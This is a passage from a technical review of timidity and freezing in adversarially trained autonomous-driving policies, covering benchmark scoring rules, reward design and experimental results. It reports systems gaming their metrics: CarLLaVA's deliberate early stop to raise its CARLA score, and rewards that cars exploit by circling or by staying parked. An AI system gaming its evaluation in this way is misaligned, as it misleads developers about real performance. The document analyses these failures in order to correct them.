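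The system that won the camera-and-sensor track of the 2024 CARLA challenge stopped on purpose. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 3.93 when the car stopped after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. The last two scores can't be reliably told apart, because repeated submissions at those distances averaged 5.9 and 5.8, and individual submissions differed by more than a point. The car waited until it was driving straight before it stopped, so that it would not block an intersection and get hit.

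Zimmerlin and colleagues go further and infer that every good entry on the leaderboard used early stopping, deliberately or not, because none completed much more than 18% of the distance. A low completion rate is weaker evidence of early stopping, since a car that gets stuck or leaves its route also has one.

In both systems, the developers added the stop as an instruction after training, so it required neither an adversary nor a timid policy. But a developer who used the same score to choose among trained policies would tend to pick one that had learned to stop.

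In March 2025, CARLA changed the infraction factor in response, explaining that under the old one continuing to move "risks higher penalties than staying still". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* now gives it as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

with a coefficient $c_j$ of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object and 0.4 for a red light. CARLA calls the new form linear, though only the sum in the denominator is. If penalties build up steadily to a total of $s$ over the whole route, the score after a fraction $x$ is $100x/(1+sx)$, which keeps rising until the end. A driver with a steady crash rate therefore no longer gains by stopping.

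The single-crash case has hardly changed. Finishing after hitting one vehicle now scores 100/1.7 = 58.8, still slightly less than a clean stop at 60%. A car that has driven cleanly to the 80% mark and faces a difficult merge would do better to stop only if its chance of hitting a vehicle were above 49%. This leaves little reason to stop unless the danger is serious. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that crashes often block the route or cause timeouts, so they lower route completion as well.

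CARLA also penalises slowness directly, which its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* did not. Each time a car completes a quarter of the route, the software compares its speed with that of nearby vehicles and adds up to 0.4 to the sum of penalties. A car that crawls the whole way without touching anything can score as little as 100/2.6 = 38, compared with 58.8 for one that keeps up with traffic and hits a vehicle. As the rule is written, a car that stops before completing the first quarter never incurs this penalty, so the drivers that Zimmerlin and colleagues stopped at around 11% of the route would not have incurred it.

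Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies completion by the infraction factor per kilometre, $I$, instead of the factor for the whole drive, giving a score of $100xI$. For a given rate of infractions, this score doubles when the distance doubles, so it penalises timidity more strongly than CARLA's current rule. The drawback is that a policy like B, whose infraction rate is measured over very few kilometres, could get an $I$ of 1 from a lucky clean start, though its short distance would still keep the score low.

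Bench2Drive, another benchmark that runs in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, according to Zimmerlin and colleagues. It reports a driving score and a success rate. A route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100, so a policy that stops before the end always fails. The benchmark also reports success separately for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. A timid policy should do well at emergency braking and badly at merging and overtaking, but so might a policy that merges boldly and crashes, so evaluations need to report the reasons for failure alongside these figures. Neither the driving score nor the success rate includes a comfort term.

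### Scores for short scenes

nuPlan simulates scenes of up to 15 seconds and compares the car with the human who drove there. Its score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by several safety checks. One of the multipliers concerns progress. A car that covers no more than 20% of the distance the human covered gets zero for the whole scene, however safe and smooth it was.

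The rule catches freezing but not ordinary slowness. If the human drove 100 metres, a car that covers 19 scores zero, while one that covers 21 loses marks only for progress. nuPlan also gives a stationary car full progress marks if the human didn't move either, which is a sensible way to excuse waiting at red lights.

nuPlan's collision check can miss collisions caused by timid driving. It counts only collisions that the car should have prevented, and excludes those in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind or while it is stopped. This exclusion is fair when a car is hit after stopping for a red light, but it also applies when a car is hit from behind after braking for no reason in moving traffic. A developer looking for over-conservatism should therefore list the excluded collisions separately.

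NAVSIM shortens the scene further. The policy sees one moment of a recorded drive and plans four seconds ahead, and the simulator carries out the plan without letting the policy revise it. The second version, introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), has surrounding vehicles that react to the ego vehicle, where the first version replayed their recorded movements. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the official weights, and the score for a scene is

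$$\text{safety checks}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The safety checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights. EP is progress, TTC is time to collision, LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort. *MORE* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures progress against the distance a rule-based planner could have covered safely. This is a better reference than the distance the human driver covered, because the human may have stopped to let someone out.

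In NAVSIM, a car that stands still when it could safely move off gets zero for progress, but if it passes everything else it scores 11/16, or 0.69 out of 1. A car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check gets the same score. A car that covers half the safe distance loses only 0.16. In nuPlan, the stationary car would score zero overall.

The two-stage form of the benchmark's second version penalizes timidity somewhat more. After the first plan, it tests the policy on pre-generated views from positions near the one the policy reached. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the final score is the first result multiplied by a weighted average of the follow-ups, with nearer positions counting more. A car that stands still in both stages would get 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.47. But a four-second plan can't show whether a car would wait four seconds or twenty before merging.

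NAVSIM also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. For instance, a policy doesn't lose comfort points for braking sharply where the human did. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports scores from before and after a correction to this filter, so a small difference between two published NAVSIM results may come from the scoring software.

### A test with a matched baseline

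None of these scores alone can establish that a policy is over-conservative, because none shows whether the delay made the car safer. To find out, the developer trains one policy against an adversary and a baseline without one, using the same network, reward and amount of training, then compares how the two drive the same scenes in ordinary traffic.

The baseline also has to match the other policy in safety. The figures below are invented.

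| Policy | Crashes per 100,000 merges | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 4 s |
| Baseline, made more careful | 10 | 7 s |
| Trained against an adversary | 10 | 12 s |

Compared with the first row, the adversarially trained policy waits eight seconds longer and has a third as many crashes, which some developers would accept. But in the second row, a simpler change achieves the same crash rate with only three seconds of added waiting, so the other five seconds are over-conservatism. A developer can produce a row like the second by raising the baseline's collision penalty or requiring larger gaps until its crash rate matches that of the adversarially trained policy.

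Comparing two policies' crash rates takes far more data than comparing their delays. If one policy crashes 10 times in 100,000 merges and the other 30 times, the difference is clear. In 10,000 merges, the expected counts are one and three, and chance could easily reverse their order. If waiting times typically vary by ten seconds from merge to merge, a thousand merges per policy are more than enough to detect a five-second difference. A small test will therefore find the delay and miss the safety gain, which may lead researchers to reject a policy that was worth its delay. Counting near misses as well as crashes helps if near misses predict crashes equally well for both policies.

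Next, both policies drive in hostile traffic. The adversary should be the same for both, and preferably not the one used in training, because the trained policy may have memorised its behaviour. If the trained policy waits two seconds longer than the baseline in ordinary traffic and ten seconds longer in hostile traffic, it is distinguishing between the two kinds of traffic reasonably well. If it waits ten seconds longer in both, it is treating ordinary drivers as attackers. If it waits no longer than the baseline in either, it has not become timid, regardless of its crash rate.

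The ordinary traffic should include drivers who respond to the ego vehicle, for the same reasons as with the crowd robot. Before calling a long stop freezing, the developer also needs evidence that there was a safe way forward. A reference planner can provide this evidence, as in NAVSIM, if it gets through the same scene safely with the same information.

### Other reasons for standing still

A car can stand still for reasons unrelated to training against worst-case traffic. The best documented is the inertia problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recorded driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, traced the problem to a misleading pattern in the recordings. A car waiting 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, produces 300 examples of zero speed, and in nearly all of them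 the driver doesn't touch the accelerator. A network that has learned to stay stopped whenever it is stopped matches the driver in more than 99% of these examples, but it may never set off when the light turns green.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car applied no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. The larger datasets contained more waiting but not enough variety to correct the pattern.

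They made the network also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which pushes it to use visual cues, such as free road or the state of a traffic light, instead of relying on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town with no other road users, success rose from 66% to 90%. Caution around traffic therefore cannot explain the failures that disappeared, although some may have been steering errors. The change did not fully eliminate inertia, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still addressed the problem four years later.

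A policy trained purely by trial and error doesn't copy recordings, so it has no reason to pick up this habit from them. A policy that learned by imitation before its adversarial training may have kept it. Inertia could also explain the highway progress lost by Zhang and colleagues' object-free system, which learned from demonstrations, but it is a less likely explanation there than at a junction because cars seldom stop on highways.

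Simple changes to a scene can separate the causes. The table gives the result to expect from each.

| Cause | Other vehicles removed | Car starts at 5 m/s instead of at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Stays stopped | Drives on until something else stops it |
| Learned fear of attack | Drives off | Hesitates when another vehicle comes near |
| Expecting nobody to make room | Drives off | Stops where traffic is dense |
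| Obstacle that isn't there | Stays stopped | Stops at the same spot |

Another check for inertia is to give the network a false speed reading. If a stationary car sets off when its speed input is set to 5 metres per second, the true reading was keeping it stopped. The developer should also look for a stopping rule outside the network, like the one in CarLLaVA.

Chance in training is harder to rule out. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of one network that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. One copy often ran into the back of other vehicles. The other crashed less but timed out more, and it tended to stop even when nothing threatened it. If they had trained the second copy against an adversary, its behavior would have clearly looked like learned timidity. A comparison of policies trained with and without an adversary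 therefore needs several training runs of each kind, and the difference between the two groups has to be larger than the differences within each group.

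## What experiments with adversarially trained drivers found

The clearest measured case of timidity after adversarial training comes from car-following. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a car to follow another on a motorway while an adversary drove the lead car and tried to cause a rear-end collision. One version of their driver ended up more than half a kilometre behind the lead car in ordinary traffic. Another kept the usual two-second headway and still had only a tenth as many collisions with hostile lead cars as the original driver.

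### A follower half a kilometre back

Kuutti and colleagues began with a small neural network trained to imitate a commercial simulator's default driver, which aims for a time headway of two seconds. The network received the car's speed, the speed difference to the lead car and the headway. It returned one number between −1 and 1, negative for the brake pedal and positive for the accelerator, and did not steer.

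The adversary drove the lead car and learned by reinforcement. Its reward at each step depended only on the follower's headway $t_h$:

$$r^A = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\,100\right)$$

The adversary receives a reward of 0.5 for a headway of two seconds, 2 for half a second, and the maximum of 100 for a collision. The researchers kept the lead car's speed between 12 and 30 m/s and limited its braking to 6 m/s² so that every collision would be avoidable.

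Kuutti and colleagues gave the follower no reward of its own. They trained it to increase the adversary's policy loss, which the adversary was trained to reduce. In effect, the follower learned to do whatever lowered the adversary's reward.

They then tested each finished driver in two ways. In ordinary traffic, the lead car drove at 17 to 40 metres per second with no adversary in control. In the hostile test, they trained five new adversaries against the driver for 2,500 episodes each and counted the collisions. The original imitation policy kept a mean headway of 1.99 seconds (57 metres) in ordinary traffic without a collision, but against the new adversaries it crashed in an average of 800 of the 2,500 episodes. The driver trained against a single fixed adversary kept a mean headway of 21.08 seconds (585 metres) and had no collisions in either test.

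This driver was over-conservative, but it hadn't frozen. Dividing its mean gap by its mean headway gives a speed of roughly 28 metres per second, close to the imitation policy's. It drove at nearly the speed of traffic but stayed a long way behind the car ahead. If every car kept that distance, one lane would carry about 170 cars an hour instead of about 1,660.

### Why the gap kept growing

This version of the training did not reward the follower for keeping up or penalize it for falling back. Doubling the headway from two seconds to four cuts the adversary's reward from 0.5 to 0.25, and at 21 seconds the reward is down to 0.05. Each additional second lowers the reward by less, but a longer gap is always better for the follower.

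Avoiding a crash in the simulation did not require such a large gap. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the lead car brakes at its limit to its lowest permitted speed, 12 m/s. On the slipperiest road in the experiment, the follower could brake at about 3.9 m/s², so with a half-second reaction time it would avoid a collision from 23 metres back. The imitation policy's 57-metre gap was therefore more than enough, and most of its 800 crashes must have come from braking too late or too gently.

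The perfect record in the hostile test is also less impressive than it looks. A follower travelling at 28 metres per second, 585 metres behind, needs at least 36 seconds to catch a lead car that may not drop below 12 metres per second. At such distances the new adversaries' reward hardly changes whatever they do, so they also had little to learn from.

The experiment had one lane and one lead car, with no junctions, no merges and no traffic behind the follower for it to delay. The adversary in the timid run was fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens when the adversary keeps adapting. Some of the gap may also have come from forgetting rather than caution. The adversary never drove faster than 30 metres per second, whereas the lead car in ordinary traffic reached 40, and a driver that had forgotten how to keep up at high speed would also have fallen behind. Kuutti and colleagues list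 both forgetting and excessive caution as risks of training only on hostile traffic.

### Tying the driver to its old habits

Their remedy was a distillation loss, a penalty for departing from what the original imitation policy would have done in the same situation. The follower then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\mathcal{L}_{\pi^A} + \lambda\,\lvert a^P - a^{IL}\rvert$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi^A}$ is the adversary's policy loss, $a^P$ is the follower's pedal action, $a^{IL}$ is the action of the original policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the follower has dropped four seconds behind, the original policy would press the accelerator to get back to two. A follower that coasts instead now incurs a penalty, so the loss does part of the job of a progress reward. It has a drawback in emergencies. If the original policy brakes too gently, the follower also incurs a penalty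 for braking harder, and the adversary's part of the loss has to outweigh it.

With this penalty and the same fixed adversary, the mean headway fell from 21.08 seconds to 3.30. But the driver crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic and in 2,490 of 2,500 hostile episodes, far more than the policy it started from. Kuutti and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the driver had learned to handle one adversary's behavior and little else.

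Letting the adversary learn alongside the follower eliminated the crashes in ordinary traffic and brought the headway to 2.02 seconds, but the 1,150 hostile collisions still exceeded the original 800. The researchers then trained one follower against several adversaries at once, each learning separately. Hostile collisions fell to 456 with 5 adversaries, 224 with 10 and 78 with 25, and the mean headway was 1.99 seconds each time. With 50 adversaries, hostile collisions rose to 320, possibly because every version had the same total of 2,500 training episodes, which left too few for each adversary.

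The driver trained with 25 adversaries is the best evidence that a driver can become more robust without making less progress. It cut hostile collisions by 90% while keeping the original following distance, so it must have learned to brake better. A developer who wanted no hostile collisions would still have picked the timid driver. Kuutti and colleagues didn't test several learning adversaries without the distillation loss, so it remains unknown whether those adversaries alone would have prevented the timidity.

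### Rewarding distance did not always prevent the loss

If a missing progress reward fully explained the slowing, drivers trained with such a reward should not slow down. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose method served as the unconstrained adversary in the AlignADV experiments, offers a test. Its reward is the distance covered towards the destination minus a penalty for collisions, so a parked car gets no reward. The researchers trained drivers on 400 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on another 100.

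The experiments compared four kinds of training traffic. The first was unaltered recorded traffic. In the second, hand-written rules replaced a vehicle's recorded path with one that attacked the ego vehicle. In the other two, software picked a likely collision from the paths proposed by a motion-prediction network, as in AlignADV. The open-loop version did this once before training, while the closed-loop version, which is CAT, did it repeatedly against the driver's latest behaviour.

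In ordinary traffic, training with CAT reduced the crash rate from 19.9% to 13.4% and barely changed route completion, which went from 72.9% to 72.5%. Training with open-loop attacks gave a crash rate of 17.2% and route completion of 68.9%. Training with rule-based attacks reduced crashes to 15.6%, but route completion fell to 62.4%. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this last driver "over-conservative", which fits the figures, since it completed ten percentage points less of the route than the CAT-trained driver and still crashed slightly more often. Both drivers had the same reward for distance, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

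CAT may have slowed the driver slightly, since fewer crashes should have raised route completion but didn't. If crashed runs covered half the route on average, crash-free runs covered 79% after training on recordings, 76% after CAT and 65% after the rule-based attacks. If crashed runs covered almost none of it, the figures are 91%, 84% and 74%. Driving off the road also lowers completion, so slower driving may not explain the whole shortfall. When Mei and colleagues repeated CAT training for their own comparison, completion rose by two points.

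Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured speed directly in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They trained four drivers on the same kinds of scenes, one each with recorded traffic, rule-based attacks, CAT and their own generator, SAGE. SAGE blends two versions of an attack network, one tuned mainly to cause collisions and the other mainly to drive realistically. During training, the blend shifts gradually towards collisions and attacks become more frequent. The four drivers' average rewards were almost exactly proportional to their route completion, which suggests that progress made up most of the reward.

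In hostile traffic generated by SAGE, the driver trained on rule-based attacks was 32% slower than the one trained on recordings, the CAT-trained driver was 22% slower, and the SAGE-trained driver was 2% faster. The SAGE-trained driver also had the lowest collision rate, at 31%, compared with 33% for the rule-based driver, 37% for the CAT-trained driver and 44% for the driver trained on recordings. Much of the slowing was probably unnecessary, because the SAGE-trained driver was faster and no less safe, although slowing down in hostile traffic can be good driving.

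The SAGE-trained driver did have an advantage, because the test attacks came from the generator it had trained with. In scenes generated by CAT, the CAT-trained driver had the fewest collisions and completed 66% of the route, about the same as the driver trained on recordings. The driver trained against rule-based attacks completed about ten percentage points less of the route than the others with every generator, including the rule-based one.

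Against a driver already trained by reinforcement learning, rule-based attacks caused a collision 66% of the time, CAT's 30% and SAGE's 28%. Nie and colleagues also scored how far the attackers' motion exceeded physical limits, and the rule-based attackers scored about 114, against 3 for CAT and 2.5 for SAGE. The rule-based attacks, which slowed drivers most, were therefore also the most effective and the least realistic. CAT and SAGE were about equally effective, yet drivers trained against them drove at very different speeds in the SAGE test. CAT's attackers crossed solid lines more often and drove less like the recorded vehicles, which may explain part of the difference. The gradual build-up in SAGE's training may explain the rest, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

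### Dense traffic with a mild and a strong adversary

The scenes in these experiments last only nine seconds and usually have one attacker. In *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) studied dense traffic at an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout. Every simulated driver has a social value orientation, an angle between 0° and 90° that sets how much weight it gives to others' rewards. Its total reward is its individual reward times the cosine of the angle, plus the others' average reward times the sine. A driver at 0° counts only its own reward, and one at 45° weights the two parts equally.

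The background drivers first learned to drive while knowing one another's angles. After that, the adversary could only give them a false angle for the ego vehicle. If the false angle makes the ego vehicle seem more considerate than it is, for example, a background driver may cut in where it would otherwise have waited. Its driving skills stay fixed, so it never learns to ram other vehicles. The researchers compared this method with FailMaker, an earlier one in which the background drivers themselves learn to make the ego vehicle fail.

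FailMaker was much stronger than the other adversary, which was mild. Among drivers trained without an adversary, success rates fell by 1 to 6 percentage points against the mild adversary and by 21 to 89 points against FailMaker. At the merge, the best of these drivers slowed from 61% on the study's speed scale to 59% with the mild adversary and to 17% with FailMaker.

The researchers then tested trained drivers in four kinds of traffic without an adversary. The ranking excluded any traffic that a driver had trained in. A driver had to get through before time ran out to succeed, so one that waited too long failed. The driver trained against the mild adversary had the highest success rate on all four road layouts and nearly always the highest speed. It also beat a driver trained in the same cooperative traffic with no adversary. The driver trained against FailMaker did worst.

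This is evidence that adversarial training can improve progress in ordinary traffic, at least when that traffic is simulated. The FailMaker result is harder to interpret because the comparison reports success rate and speed but doesn't separate crashes from time-outs, so a low success rate could come from either a timid driver or a reckless one.

The reward again included a progress term, which at each step gave +1 for maximum speed and −1 for standing still, multiplied by a small weight. A failure subtracted a much larger amount. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty for standing still forever is at most ten times the penalty for one step. If the penalty for a failure is larger than that total, and a strong adversary makes failure nearly certain if the driver keeps moving, stopping gives the higher return, as in the merge game. A speed reward of this size can therefore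 keep a driver moving against a mild adversary but not against a strong one.

### When the adversary disturbs the controls

An older experiment had mixed results on efficiency. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer used an adversary to disturb the steering and acceleration of a car on an empty road. Some drivers trained in a zero-sum game became too conservative. The adversary nearly always applied the largest disturbance allowed, which could overwhelm a driver that was still learning and leave it stuck performing poorly.

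Ma and colleagues added a reward for the adversary to keep its disturbances small, to discourage it from using more force than it needed. They also tried fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. They ran each driver 500 times in every test and measured efficiency as the average reward without its collision part, which left speed, smooth control and position in the lane.

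The driver trained with both changes had no collisions under random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Under strong disturbances, it also received a higher reward than the baseline driver, which was trained without an adversary. When the researchers limited how quickly the steering could respond or changed the distance between the axles, it was safer than the baseline but slightly less efficient. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers were both less safe and less efficient than the baseline.

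Efficiency rose in some tests and fell in others, even for the best method. The measure also can't show whether a driver became timid, because a car that weaves within its lane at full speed may score the same as one that drives slowly and straight.

### Slowing that nobody timed

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, report that cars slowed after being retrained against an adversary, but give no speeds. They first trained two cars to cross a T-junction in the CARLA simulator, with a reward that included distance and forward speed, then retrained both with an adversary present. They used two adversaries, rewarding one mainly for collisions and the other for driving off the road but not for hitting another car. The second adversary's erratic driving still disturbed the two cars more.

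Sharif and Marijan write that the cars "slowed down" after colliding with others during retraining against the collision-seeking adversary. Consistent with that, the time to the first collision rose from 60 to 92 seconds for one car and from 28 to 114 seconds for the other. But the cars also collided more, with their scores for collisions with other cars rising from 0.19 to 0.26 and from 0.10 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for off-road steering errors fell from 0.16 to 0.04 and from 0.38 to 0.21. After retraining against the off-road adversary, the scores for collisions with other cars fell from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.40 to 0.07.

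If the cars did slow down after training against the collision-seeking adversary, they made less progress without having fewer collisions, though the lower speed may have helped them stay on the road. The researchers tested them only with the adversary present, in 50 episodes per condition, so it is unknown how they would have crossed the junction in ordinary traffic.

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera added a speed bonus because their first reward function scored slow and fast cars equally. They initially set the bonus so high that the car only accelerated and soon crashed. They then lowered the bonus and trained a driver against adversarial cars. Over 100 test runs among such cars, this driver earned more reward and lasted longer than one trained in rule-based traffic. The paper reports neither speed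 nor distance, so it is unclear whether the driver lasted longer by avoiding crashes or by hanging back.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses simulated attacks to correct an existing driving policy. On scenes not used for tuning, failures fell by 30% to 37.5%, and mean acceleration fell by 98% at one setting and 131% at the other. The paper interprets this as more conservative driving in unfamiliar surroundings. A fall of more than 100% means the average changed sign, presumably from speeding up to slowing down. However, the percentages don't show how large the change was in absolute terms. A drop from 0.1 to −0.03 m/s² would be a 130% fall but too small for a passenger to notice.

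### How often researchers measured timidity

Few of these studies measured timidity well. Only four of the nine discussed here report average speed or following distance: ARC, the traffic-flow study, SAGE and *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The last trains both an ordinary reinforcement learner and its own method in recorded and in adversarial traffic, and tabulates speed and acceleration next to success and collisions. That design can separate the effect of the adversary from that of the learning method.

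CAT measures progress only by route completion, Ma and colleagues report a combined reward, and *Evaluation as Evolution* reports mean acceleration. The two remaining studies report neither speed nor completion. The most direct evidence about the car on the slip road would be a count of refused gaps or the waiting time at a merge, and none of these measures is either.

The results from 2018 and 2021 show that timidity can arise, but they come from small networks on simple roads, so they are weak evidence of how often it arises in current systems. Each row of the table compares a driver with one trained without an adversary, except the row for Sharif and Marijan, which compares the same two cars before and after retraining.

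| Study | Adversary | Progress rewarded? | Change in collisions | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2018 | Disturbs the controls, with a reward for restraint and self-play | Speed | None under disturbances; fewer with altered steering or axles | Higher reward under strong disturbances, slightly lower with altered steering or axles |
| Kuutti and colleagues, 2021 | One fixed lead car | No | Hostile: 800 to 0 | Headway 1.99 s to 21.08 s |
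| Kuutti and colleagues, 2021 | 25 learning lead cars | No, but tied to the original policy | Hostile: 800 to 78 | Headway unchanged at 1.99 s |
| Sharif and Marijan, 2021 | Collision-seeking car | Distance and speed | Hostile: higher for both cars | Described as slower, not measured |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023 | Rule-based attacks | Distance | Ordinary: 19.9% to 15.6% | Completion 72.9% to 62.4% |
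| Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023 | CAT | Distance | Ordinary: 19.9% to 13.4% | Completion 72.9% to 72.5% |
| Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023 | False social angle | Speed | Not given separately | Higher success, and higher speed in most cases |
| Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023 | FailMaker | Speed | Not given separately | Lowest success and speed overall |
| Nie and colleagues, 2025 | SAGE | Apparently | Hostile: 44% to 31% | Hostile: speed up 2% |
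| Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025 | Collision-seeking cars | Speed | Not given; episodes lasted longer | Not measured |
| *Evaluation as Evolution*, 2026 | Generated attacks | Learns from corrections | Unseen scenes: failures down 30% to 37.5% | Mean acceleration down 98% to 131% |

The three largest measured losses of progress followed training against a frozen lead car, scripted attacks, and background drivers that learned to make the ego vehicle fail. The adversaries that stayed closer to normal driving (CAT, SAGE and the false social angle) reduced progress little or not at all in these rows. The main exception is the CAT-trained driver, which drove slowly in the SAGE test. This pattern comes from only a handful of simulations, and in four of the rows, researchers were testing their own method against competing methods they had set up themselves.

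## Paying the driver for progress and ordinary driving

Rewarding a driver for progress doesn't guarantee that it will make more. The drivers that Zhang, Li and colleagues trained against rule-based attacks were rewarded for distance and still lost ten points of route completion. Whether such a reward keeps a car moving depends on its size relative to the crash penalty and on exactly what earns it.

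### How large the reward has to be

Suppose a policy receives $\alpha$ points per metre and loses $C$ points for a crash. If it averages $D$ metres between crashes, it earns $\alpha D - C$ for each of those stretches, while a parked car earns nothing. Driving is therefore the better choice when

$$D > \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

With one point per metre and a crash penalty of 200, the policy will drive as long as it averages more than 200 metres between crashes, or fewer than five crashes per kilometre. For the policy to drive only when it averages more than 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the developer would need a penalty of 100 million.

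Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made a similar calculation for nine published rewards. They first compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver has. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which nobody should hold to road standards.)

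Developers set such lenient penalties because an untrained policy that crashes every 50 metres will stay parked if $C/\alpha$ is above 50 metres, and a policy that stays parked learns nothing about driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that is raised to its proper value as the driving improves.

An adversary shortens $D$, which brings back the beginner's problem. Suppose a policy averages 5 kilometres between crashes in ordinary traffic and 150 metres against its adversary. With $C/\alpha$ at 200 metres, it stops driving during adversarial training. Lowering the ratio to 100 metres gets it moving again, but driving then earns a net positive reward at up to ten crashes per kilometre, in ordinary traffic too. The waiting penalty in the merge game had the same defect.

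### Metres, speed, waiting and arrival

With a reward per metre, a car that takes ten minutes to cover a kilometre gets the same total as one that takes a minute, apart from discounting. If the software counts distance driven instead of distance along the route, the car can also collect reward by driving in circles, a loophole that Knox and colleagues describe as common. *Beyond Policy Support* measures progress along the route and caps it at the distance the speed limit allows, so speeding adds no reward. A crash replaces the reward for the whole 3.2-second stretch with −5, so metres covered just before the impact can't offset the penalty, which they can in ADV-0.

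A reward for speed puts slow driving at a disadvantage at every step, but it may have little effect if its weight is small. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) penalises departures from a desired speed and warns that too small a weight produces a very slow or stationary car. Too large a weight has the opposite effect, as Srinivasan, Paras and Bera found when their first speed bonus produced a car that only accelerated.

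The speed reward also interacts with the form of the crash penalty. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises standing still by 4 points per step and a crash at $v$ metres per second by $1000(v^2+0.5)$ points. If waiting for a clear road would take 100 steps, the car would lose 400 points. Crossing at the top speed of 6 metres per second, where the crash penalty is 36,500, is worthwhile only if the crash risk is below about 1%. At 1 metre per second the crash penalty is 1,500, so crossing is worthwhile at a risk of up to about 27%, leaving aside the penalty for moving slowly. This reward therefore favours creeping out into traffic. That may be sensible in a car park, but the formula omits the other vehicle's speed, which determines most of the damage on a motorway.

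A penalty for standing still targets freezing most directly. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling, compared with a base penalty of 5 for a collision and another 5 for ending the episode. If the idling penalty applied at every step, a few steps of waiting would outweigh a crash. The software would therefore need an accurate rule for identifying unnecessary stops, because penalizing the car for waiting at a red light would teach it to drive through.

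*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) subtracts 0.1 from the reward at every step to keep the car in motion. But the car loses this whether or not it moves, so the penalty only encourages it to finish the episode sooner. The speed reward, up to 8 points per step at the desired speed, gives a much stronger reason to move. Penalties other than those for crashes can also cause freezing. The same paper warns that an excessive penalty for straying from the lane can teach the car to wait until the episode runs out.

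A developer can directly reward a car for merging from a slip road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) adds a reward that the car receives when it has moved from the slip road into a defined zone of the motorway. The car can't earn this reward by driving in circles, but it earns as much for merging after twenty seconds as after two, unless discounting or another term penalises the delay.

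### Route completion as the main reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the usual collection of terms with one main payment, the percentage of the route covered at each step:

$$r_t = RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is that percentage, and each factor $p_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 1. One factor falls to zero as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Another halves the reward if a one-second forecast shows a collision. A crash ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, and $T$ subtracts one more point. The episode also ends if the car hardly moves for 90 seconds.

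They compared this with the reward from Roach, an earlier driving policy. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for matching the speed, position and direction that hand-written rules prescribe. At a red light the prescribed speed is zero, so a waiting car gets the full speed reward. The policy sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would get that reward again at the next red. With more data in each training update, it didn't drive at all on many routes, since a stationary car still got the rewards for position and direction. This training had no adversary, so a badly designed reward can cause freezing without one.

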